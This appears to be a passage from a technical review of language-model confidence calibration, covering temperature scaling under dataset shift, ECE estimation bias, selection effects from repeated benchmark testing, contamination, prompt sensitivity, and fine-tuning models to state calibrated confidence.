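Tuning on several datasets at once does not solve the problem if the model's confidence stays the same when its accuracy differs between them. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 on two datasets of equal size, and its accuracy is 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. Pooled accuracy is 0.7 and pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the ECE on each dataset is 0.2. The pooled ECE is also zero only because the datasets are the same size. A user who draws four fifths of their questions from the harder dataset will see an accuracy of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.12.

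*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) reports that a model can have a low calibration error on a combined dataset and higher errors on its parts. The paper uses MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One language model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 on five subjects combined, but a higher ECE on each subject alone. The highest, on virology, was 250% above the combined figure. Meta's LLaMA-65B had a lower ECE on all of MMLU than on most of the individual subjects, because its overconfidence in some subjects offset its underconfidence in others.

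Part of that difference probably comes from small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.11 if its confidences were all near 0.7 and each bin held only ten answers, because accuracy in such a small bin varies by chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU has few questions per subject, but they report the same finding on XNLI, which has larger samples. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the examples cover ten genres in each of 15 languages, for a total of 150 domains.

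### Temperature scaling when the data shift

The standard way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling. A model that chooses among several options computes a number for each, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the conversion. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which option it chooses. Researchers choose $T$ using labelled questions kept out of training.

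With two options, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power $1/T$. At $T = 2$, the odds for a confidence of 0.9 fall from 9 to 3, which lowers the confidence to 0.75, and a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55. A confidence of 0.5 has odds of 1, so it stays at 0.5 at every temperature. If accuracy at that confidence fell to 0.20, as on the harder questions above, no temperature could correct the mismatch, even one fitted on the target dataset's own labels.

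Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single temperature works well on new examples from the same source. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether it still works when the data change in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They fitted the temperature on ordinary images and tested it on distorted ones, using 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities each. The ECE was low for mild distortion and rose significantly as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling still did much better than no recalibration, but averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did better still under strong distortion.

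Ovadia and colleagues also tested models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. They simulated a shift in the data by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. On the shifted data, the model with temperature scaling fitted to the original data had a worse Brier score than the same model without scaling.

These networks were small by current standards, and the distortions were artificial. Li and colleagues tested larger language models, though these date from 2023. They used 2,000 mixtures of domains as test data, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology, and tried two ways of choosing a temperature. One used labelled data from all domains together, while the other used only 20 labelled questions from the mixture being tested.

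| Average ECE | PaLM2-Large, XNLI | PaLM2-Large, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all domains | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature from 20 labels | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |

A single temperature hardly helped, because it would have to lower confidence in some subjects and raise it in others. Fitting a temperature to each mixture would avoid that conflict, but 20 labels are too few. With 20 labels, even the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the fitted temperatures made calibration worse overall.

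Separate benchmarks can differ far more than the subjects within MMLU. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked three open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, and compared the reply with their accuracy over 100 sampled answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an average accuracy of 3.9% on SimpleQA, which contains hard factual questions, and 95.8% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Its verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.36 on SimpleQA and 0.01 on GSM8K. The low ECE on GSM8K is weak evidence for the method, because high confidence is nearly always justified there.

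Yang and colleagues recalibrated the confidences with isotonic regression, which fits the best map from scores to confidences that never decreases as the score rises. Fitting it on labels from each dataset reduced the error on SimpleQA to 0.03. Another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, reached an ECE of 0.014 on SimpleQA after recalibration, though the rank correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was only 0.09. The model answers about 2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.02 would do as well. On GSM8K, where its accuracy is 93%, the same constant would be off by 0.91.

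In one comparison, they fitted the recalibration map on 918 problems from the 1983 to 2023 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on 90 problems from 2024 to 2026. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.52 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.29 to 0.16 for Olmo, but on the other six datasets it brought both models below 0.10. The older problems may have appeared in the models' training data, which would make the models more accurate on them than on new problems at the same confidence. With only 90 test problems, some of the remaining error could also be due to chance.

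### Phrases in place of numbers

People often express confidence in phrases such as "fairly certain", which linguists call epistemic markers. A model's use of such a phrase can be informative even if it differs from a person's. If a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 65% of the time on every dataset, a reader could treat the phrase as a confidence score of 0.65. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the accuracy associated with each phrase stays the same across datasets.

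They asked seven models to answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law, and to include one such phrase in each answer. For each model and dataset, they computed how often answers containing each phrase were correct on the training questions. GPT-4o, for example, used "fairly certain" 31 times on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and was right 20 times, so the phrase got a confidence of 0.645. They then used these values as confidences on the test questions of the same dataset and the other six, which is recalibration with a phrase as the raw score. For comparison, they also asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and used it without any fitting.

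| Average ECE | All seven models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, same dataset | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Phrases, other datasets | 0.177 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Stated number, no fitting | 0.166 | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Changing the dataset more than doubled the average error. On the same dataset, the phrases did better than the stated numbers for six of the seven models, but the comparison favours the phrases because only they were fitted to labels. When the labels came from another dataset, the phrases did worse than the numbers for six of the seven models, though the difference was tiny for one of those six.

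Two further measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest why the tables did not transfer. First, the accuracy of a phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (average correlation 0.76), as one would expect if the model used the same phrases on easy and hard datasets. Second, the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. If "pretty sure" was more accurate than "likely" on one dataset, it was often less accurate on another. Rarely used phrases did not account for this, because the correlation was still 0.21 among phrases used at least 100 times. But most phrases had similar accuracies, so small changes could reorder them.

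Rankings can also differ between datasets in the same field. Between GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B. Both values are low, but well above the models' averages over all pairs of datasets (0.12 and 0.11), so similar subject matter seems to help somewhat. More accurate models also used phrases more consistently, but it is unclear how far that trend continues, because only seven models were tested and none were recent.

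### Correcting for a new accuracy

If a change of dataset affects only overall accuracy, there is a simple correction. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the first factor then stays the same and only the second changes. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the overall accuracies on the source and the target. The corrected confidence $c'$ follows from the old confidence $c$ by

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{a_B/(1-a_B)}{a_A/(1-a_A)}.$$

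On the harder questions above, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.325, so the odds of a correct answer fell from 1.86 to 0.48, and the multiplier is about 0.26. A confidence of 0.75 has odds of 3, which become 0.78 after multiplying, for a corrected confidence of 0.44. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.21. The actual accuracies are 0.45 and 0.20, so the correction reduces the ECE from 0.30 to about 0.01. A small error remains because the first factor changed slightly, with 43% of wrong answers having the higher confidence on the source and 41% on the target.

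This correction requires a labelled sample from the target dataset. With 200 labels, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is $\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675/200}$, or about 3 percentage points. An estimate that is too high by that much would give 0.47 and 0.23 instead of 0.44 and 0.21, which is still far better than no correction. Fitting a new map requires more labels, because dividing the same 200 among ten bins leaves only 20 in each, and the standard error within a bin can be as high as 11 percentage points.

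The correction can make calibration worse when its assumption is false. On the new mix of questions, overall accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.55, although each confidence level still matched the accuracy of the answers given at that level. Applying the formula there would lower 0.75 to 0.66 and 0.5 to 0.40, raising the ECE from zero to 0.10. It is safer to use the same labels to find the odds multiplier that makes average confidence equal accuracy on the target. On the new mix the two are already equal, so the scores don't change. On the harder questions, this method also gives 0.44 and 0.21. Neither method can repair a change in the order of the scores, because multiplying all the odds by one number keeps them in the same order. Correcting the phrases in Liu and colleagues' experiment would require new labels for each phrase.

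### Calibration within many groups

Another approach is to prepare for a change of dataset in advance. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection as well as overall:

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c,\; x \in G) \approx c \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ and every confidence } c,$$

where $x$ is the question. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to "chemistry", "long questions" and "questions with a number in the answer".

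One way to do this is to find a group and a confidence level where accuracy and confidence differ, set the confidence for those answers to their observed accuracy, and repeat. If those answers make up a share $w$ of the data and the gap is $\delta$, the step lowers the Brier score by $w\delta^2$. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to stop. With the two pooled datasets as groups, it would replace the confidence of 0.7 with 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, lowering the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

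Calibration within each group protects against changes in the groups' proportions. If a target dataset mixes the same groups differently, and each group's questions are otherwise the same, accuracy at confidence $c$ is an average of values that are all close to $c$. Calibration within groups does not protect against questions that differ from the source in a way that no group captures. The topic rule was calibrated within both topics on the source, but it still failed because the groups did not separate questions by difficulty.

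Adding groups increases coverage but requires more labels. Checking MMLU's 57 subjects at five confidence levels each, with 200 labels per combination, would take 57,000 labelled questions, about four times as many as MMLU's test set contains. Someone also has to choose the groups beforehand, and a method needs a way to identify which group a new question belongs to.

Li and colleagues' few-shot recalibration avoids collecting labels for each new mixture. They trained a second language model, LLaMA-7B, to infer the right map from 20 questions without answers. It outputs a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among all those above each of ten confidence thresholds. Subtraction then gives the accuracy between any two thresholds. If 64 of the 80 answers above 0.5 are right (80%), and 45 of the 50 above 0.7 are right (90%), then 19 of the 30 answers in between are right,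 or 63%.

They trained it on 20,000 mixtures built from labelled domains, for which they could compute the true curve. They penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates, because an overestimate leads users to accept answers they should reject.

On the 2,000 test mixtures, the method reached an ECE of 0.045 on XNLI and 0.053 on MMLU for PaLM2-Large, and 0.074 on MMLU for LLaMA-65B. All three errors are lower than those from either form of temperature scaling, but the true curves would give errors of 0.009 to 0.016. The method closed only about 19% to 38% of the gap between no recalibration and recalibration with the true curves.

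Few-shot recalibration helped more clearly in choosing a threshold above which at least 90% of answers are right. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, a threshold from one curve for all domains met this goal in 64% of mixtures, and few-shot recalibration met it in 85%. However, with few-shot recalibration the user accepted 80% of the correct answers, down from 88% with the single curve. When Li and colleagues excluded ten of XNLI's domains from training and tested on mixtures of those ten, the success rates were 63% with the single curve and 74% with few-shot recalibration.

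The excluded domains were new combinations of genre and language within a familiar task, a much smaller change than moving from trivia to competition mathematics. The method works without labels because it can identify the subject from the questions, and its training data show how accurate the first model is on that subject at each confidence level. Confidence models trained on many whole datasets extend the same idea. If harder geography questions read like easy ones, the method would probably still apply the curve for the easy ones, and detecting the mistake would require labels from the new dataset.

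## How does repeated testing on one benchmark flatter a calibration method?

Researchers can also benefit from a dataset's labels without fitting anything to them. If they try 20 methods, prompts or settings on the same test questions and report the lowest error, they have used the labels to choose which result readers see. This selection favours lucky results as well as good methods, because chance affects every measured score.

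### The measured error of a perfectly calibrated model

Chance alone pushes ECE above zero. Suppose a bin holds $n$ answers, all with confidence $p$, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The share of correct answers still varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and ECE counts the size of this gap whatever its direction. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. With $N$ questions spread equally over $B$ bins, the expected ECE is therefore about

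$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{N}}.$$

For confidences near 0.7, this gives the following values for a model whose true error is zero.

| Questions | 1 bin | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

A method with an ECE of 0.05 on 500 questions may be perfectly calibrated, with the measured error due to chance. A method that gives every answer the same confidence fills only one bin, so its chance error is about a third of that of an equally calibrated method that fills ten.

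Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias using artificial data with known calibration error, based on the outputs of ten image classifiers. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a related simulation, tests with fewer than 500 examples reliably detected only miscalibration above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 examples.

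Binning can also make ECE too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recalibrated a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 15 bins its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. They measured this on 25,000 images, which was enough data for small bins. On a few hundred questions, finer bins would mostly add noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the total bias and find the number of bins that minimises those bounds.

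For squared calibration error, which is Murphy's reliability term, there is a simple correction from meteorology. It subtracts from each bin the squared gap that chance would produce:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left[(c_k - a_k)^2 - \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k - 1}\right].$$

If a bin holds 50 answers with confidence 0.70 and 31 are right, the squared gap is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$ and the correction is 0.0048, which leaves 0.0016. If 34 were right, the result would be −0.0040. Negative values are needed so that chance errors in different bins can cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that, because of this, the number of labelled answers needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number itself. They also offer a correction for ECE, which did well in their experiments but has no such proof.

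Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, and propose adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. To check whether a better estimate leads to better choices, they used measured error to pick one of three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. Standard ECE led them to the best method for three classifiers, about as many as random choice would, and their version did so for seven. Ten classifiers is a small sample, and the "best" method was itself estimated from fitted curves.

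### The best of 20 equal methods

Suppose a researcher tests 20 perfectly calibrated methods on 500 questions each, with ten bins. The measured ECEs average 0.052, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 20 will average around 0.03, about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. On new questions from the same source, the winner's expected ECE is 0.052 again. A paper that compared the winner with a typical competitor would report a 40% reduction in calibration error, although the two methods are equally good.

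A researcher can easily reach 20 attempts by trying five prompts with four random seeds each. The reported result can be misleading even if the researcher didn't intend it to be and computed every score correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its result on another, provided they don't use the second set to make the choice.

Assuming independence overstates the effect when the methods score the same answers, because they then share much of their random error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, chance lowers the winner's ECE by half as much, and its expected ECE is about 0.04.

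### When the noise has heavy tails

Methods usually do differ in quality. Let $G$ be a method's true quality, $M$ its measured quality, and

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is noise that doesn't depend on $G$. If both are normally distributed and vary equally, half of the winner's measured lead over the average is real and half is luck. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Selection still helps, but the winner is not as good as it looks.

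The damage can be greater if the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse noise that follows a power law, with a density proportional to $x^{-\beta}$ at size $x$. Among candidates of quality $g$ whose measured score exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average score is

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta - 2}.$$

Suppose true quality ranges from 0 to 1, $\beta = 3.5$, and the threshold is 2. Candidates of quality 1 that pass the threshold have an average score of 2.67, while those of quality 0 have an average of 3.33. The worse candidates needed a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Above the threshold, a higher score therefore indicates lower quality. With normal noise, the correlation between score and quality also shrinks as selection becomes stricter,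 but extremely slowly, and it stays positive.

Sampling noise in ECE is close to the mild case, because ECE is bounded and averages over many answers. Larger discrepancies can come from grading bugs, leaked answers, or methods that reach a low ECE with uninformative confidence scores. Suppose 19 of the 20 methods are calibrated and informative, while the last assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. On 500 questions, the last method's expected ECE is 0.016, compared with about 0.03 for the lowest of the other 19. Selection by ECE will therefore usually choose the last method, even though its confidence scores do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

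### Learning from the test set between attempts

So far, the candidate methods were fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, researchers use one result to design the next method, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls adaptive overfitting. For $k$ methods fixed in advance, the largest error in measured accuracy on $n$ questions grows only as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Going from 20 methods to 400 raises that bound by about 40%. Adaptive choices can produce much larger errors with few attempts.

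If 100 rules each label 500 answers "right" or "wrong" by coin flip, each rule will agree with the truth about half the time, a little more or less by luck. An analyst who sees the scores can reverse every rule that scored below half and then take a majority vote. The vote will agree with the truth on about 64% of these answers, but on only 50% of new ones. Picking the single best rule instead would give about 56% on the original 500.

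Using fresh questions for every attempt prevents this, but it requires many questions. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number required. To keep 20 measured accuracies within 2 percentage points of their true values with 95% probability, about 8,400 questions are enough if the models are fixed in advance. If each model is instead chosen after seeing earlier results and tested on a new set, the total is about 167,000. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs fewer questions, the reusable holdout, which adds noise to the results that the analyst sees. The noise obscures chance effects from individual questions, and in the worst case it allows quadratically more queries than exact scores do.

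Repeated testing seems to have distorted accuracy benchmarks less than this theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories, by closely following the original procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, and attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to adaptive overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that newer models, whose designers had more time to adapt to the old test set, also did better on the new one. It offers the models' similarity to one another as one reason overfitting has been limited. Another reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers often check only whether they have beaten the previous best result, which reveals little about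 the test set.

### Does this reassurance extend to calibration?

No published study appears to have repeated this test for calibration error by collecting new questions with the old procedure and checking whether well-known methods keep their advantage. The accuracy results alone are weak grounds for confidence, for several reasons.

Studies of language model calibration often use about a thousand questions or fewer, while ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images. The gains these studies report may also be only a few hundredths of ECE, which is comparable to the noise. Image classifiers improved by much larger margins, so luck was less likely to change their ranking. Having many categories also makes it harder to overfit a test set by reusing it, whereas confidence concerns only two outcomes, right and wrong.

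Classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking changed little. Calibration is more sensitive to such a drop, because a calibrated model becomes overconfident when its accuracy falls unless its confidence falls too. A calibration result can therefore fail to hold on a careful reproduction of a dataset even if nobody overfitted the original.

Adaptive overfitting may be small for some calibration methods. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, which leaves little room to fit the peculiarities of a test set. When methods score the same answers, chance affects their results in much the same way, so picking the best one benefits less from luck. Overfitting is more of a worry where researchers choose among many prompts, layers or training runs.

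### Questions the model has seen before

Even a single test can be misleading if the model's training text contained the benchmark's questions or the data behind them, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how a model that has memorised a text assigns very high probability to its continuation. Token-based confidence then rises along with accuracy, and calibration can look better than it is on new questions. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and answers all of the leaked questions and 80% of the others correctly. If half of the benchmark has leaked, the model's ECE is zero on the benchmark but 0.1 on new questions of the same kind.

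The best recent evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on LifeEval, a benchmark they created. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They computed the correct probability from public US life tables, which were probably in many models' training data. Another language model judged whether each response drew on specific values from the tables, and found strong evidence of this in 22% of responses and no evidence in 51%.

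| Model | Strong evidence | ECE, all responses | ECE, no evidence | Responses with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.085 | 0.084 | 706 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 0.063 | 0.071 | 483 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.5% | 0.185 | 0.093 | 238 |
| o3 | 50% | 0.029 | 0.050 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 0.025 | 0.029 | 35 |

Without the suspect responses, ECE was higher for seven of the 11 models and lower for four. It increased for o3, as expected if memorisation had made the model look better calibrated, but that result is based on 36 responses. Removing responses also changed the mix of questions. Llama's average score rose from 54% to 66% on the remaining responses, so these were probably easier, and that alone could have reduced its overconfidence. A better test would compare leaked questions with new ones of equal difficulty.

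### The choice of prompt

The wording around a question can change a model's confidence even when its answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect in 20 combinations of five open models and four datasets. They had each model answer and state its confidence, then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed. They computed the average probability of the answer's tokens, varying only the text in front of the answer.

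This token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average ECE was almost identical, at 0.309 and 0.308, because token confidence was usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt. Which prompt gave the lower ECE depended on the dataset's difficulty. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Someone who chose the prompt on an easy dataset would therefore usually choose the wrong one for a hard dataset.

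The prompt also affected how well token confidence ranked the answers, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt reversed whether token or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Most of the change came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang compared the original prompt with one that asked only for a short guess, the difference was much smaller and there were no clear reversals.

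Stated confidence seems more stable, at least in stronger models. *Look It Up* (2025) used two similar wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the wordings. But a uniform shift does not lower the correlation. If one wording raised every confidence by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but a previously calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.1. Benchmark software typically uses a single prompt, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) observes, so a published ECE rarely shows how much it depends on the wording.

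### Answer formats and grading

The answer format determines how often a guess is right. A model that guesses but reports a confidence of 0.8 is overconfident by 0.3 on true-or-false questions, by 0.55 with four options, and by nearly 0.8 when it has to write the answer itself.

The rule for grading free-text answers can affect how well calibrated a method looks. By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match instead, with the same answers and confidences, lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on three of their datasets. It also moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.18 when token confidence was computed after the bare question. Stated confidence was already too high, so lower accuracy made it look worse, while token confidence was mostly too low and looked better.

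Results for the same model also vary widely between benchmarks. Michael and colleagues tested models on SciQ, which has four-option science questions, and on HaluEval, where the model rates an answer that the prompt supplies and presents as the model's own. About half of the HaluEval answers are false. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.05 on SciQ and 0.45 on HaluEval, while o3 had 0.15 on SciQ and 0.02 on HaluEval. Format may not account for all of the difference, because the benchmarks also differ in content. A developer who reported only one of them could make either model look better than the other.

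LifeEval shows how difficulty alone can have this effect, because its questions differ only in age, sex and the permitted margin of error. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the correct probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, they were 81% and 92%. Confidence rose with accuracy, but too slowly, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On a straight line between these two points, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. On a benchmark of that difficulty, the models' average confidence would match their accuracy without any recalibration.

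## Does fine-tuning on confidence labels transfer to new datasets?

Unlike recalibration, fine-tuning changes the model itself, training it on further examples so that it states better confidences. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer questions with known answers, often several times each.
2. Estimate the chance that each answer is correct.
3. Write that estimate after the answer, as in "The answer is Yorkshire and my confidence score is 0.62".
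4. Train the model to produce this text when it sees the question.

Methods differ mainly in the second step, because grading one answer shows whether it is right but not how likely it was to be right. As with recalibration, the estimates depend on the source dataset, so a good fit on that dataset may not help on others.

### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, reported what they believed was the first language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and arithmetic questions generated by a program. They sorted the questions into types by operation, number of digits and number format, and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the confidence target for every question of that type. Lin and colleagues note that these targets are crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could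 get a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

In "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words", Lin et al. fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. They then tested it on Multiply-divide, which has harder operations, and Multi-answer, which has questions with many correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 21% on the training set and 65% on Multi-answer, so good calibration on Multi-answer required much higher confidence than in training.

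| | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "true", tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Token probability, not tuned | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the tuned confidence was still too low but clearly better than the alternatives. On Multiply-divide, it did no better than the constant, and the model's untuned token probabilities had the best Brier score.

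A constant matched to each test set's accuracy would have had a Brier score of 0.244 on Multi-answer and 0.146 on Multiply-divide. These values are the uncertainty term, calculated by subtracting the square of the original constant's ECE from its Brier score. The tuned confidence beat this stricter standard on Multi-answer but not on Multiply-divide. In a second comparison in the same paper, its Brier scores were 0.290 on Multi-answer and 0.127 on Multiply-divide, so it beat the standard only on Multiply-divide. The evidence that tuning taught GPT-3 to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on new question types is therefore weaker than it appears from the first table.

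The second comparison tested whether GPT-3 had learned only simple signs of difficulty. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same targets using the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression did worse than GPT-3 on Multiply-divide (Brier score 0.177) but almost as well on Multi-answer (0.297), even though it could not learn from the training set how hard multiplication was. GPT-3's confidence was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, which is better evidence that it already had some relevant information.

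Lin and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy changed a lot between their training and test sets, but the content and format of the questions did not. All the questions were short arithmetic problems, and the paper left open whether calibration would carry over to history, biology or long answers.

### Many datasets and right-or-wrong labels

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used a much more varied training set of about 20,000 examples from 16 benchmark datasets. They tuned LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and a chat version of each. They measured confidence with a tuned version of P(True), here the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct, instead of having the model write a number.

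The training labels record only whether each answer was right. They don't need to include probabilities estimated in advance, because training uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Kapoor and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additions to the network and leaves its original weights fixed. They also penalised predictions that strayed far from those of the original model. The average ECE was 0.108 with this penalty and 0.299 without it.

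They examined three kinds of transfer:

- **Subject.** The training data had almost no social science questions, but the confidences were about as good there as in other subjects.
- **Format.** Models tuned on multiple-choice questions gave useful confidences on open-ended ones, and the reverse. The results were almost as good as after tuning on the target format, although moving from multiple choice to open-ended questions was harder.
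- **Solvability.** Tuned models gave lower confidence to questions with no known answer than untuned models did.

About 1,000 labelled examples were almost as useful as 20,000. Temperature scaling on held-out labelled examples also lowered the reported calibration errors, so they are not low because of fine-tuning alone.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much the confidence depended on the answer itself. They kept the right-or-wrong labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options. The model could then predict the labels only from the questions, for example by learning which topics it often gets wrong. The resulting confidences were surprisingly good, about as good as those from a probe, but clearly worse than those from normal training. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the model to recognize hard questions and, to some extent, to judge answers.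 Only the ability to judge answers could help when a topic's questions become harder without looking different.

Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were correct better than LLaMA-2 7B did. This is consistent with a model checking answers against its own knowledge, whichever model gave them, so the ability to judge answers may not be self-knowledge. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards.

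### Three source datasets and three new ones

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also tested written confidence, but with larger differences between the training and test datasets. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (general knowledge questions).

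They sampled ten answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the most common one. This share overstates accuracy because a model can repeat the same mistake, so they replaced it with the observed accuracy of answers with that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement of eight in ten might correspond to an accuracy of 0.35. They then added random noise of up to 0.05 to these values and trained the model to state the most common answer with the resulting confidence. The noise had no clear effect on ECE or AUROC, but it made the stated confidences more varied. On TriviaQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different values with noise and 12 without it.

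Tuning on one dataset at a time gave these results for GPT-4.1-mini on held-out questions. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Tuned on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.53 | 0.41, 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.05, 0.68 | 0.16, 0.61 | 0.04, 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.08, 0.62 | 0.04, 0.76 | 0.10, 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.20, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.63 | 0.08, 0.83 |

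Calibration error fell sharply in every case, even on datasets not used for tuning. Discrimination transferred less well. AUROC rose by an average of 0.16 on the dataset used for tuning but by only 0.05 on the other two, and tuning on GSM8K lowered it on TriviaQA. Tuning on TriviaQA also reduced GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, but barely changed Llama's.

The large drops in ECE are less impressive than they look, because before tuning the model was almost always confident but usually wrong on all three test sets. Its accuracy was 0.30 on MMLU-Pro, 0.21 on GSM8K and 0.49 on TriviaQA. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.3 would produce an average ECE of about 0.09 on these sets, lower than the average of 0.16 for the six results where the dataset changed.

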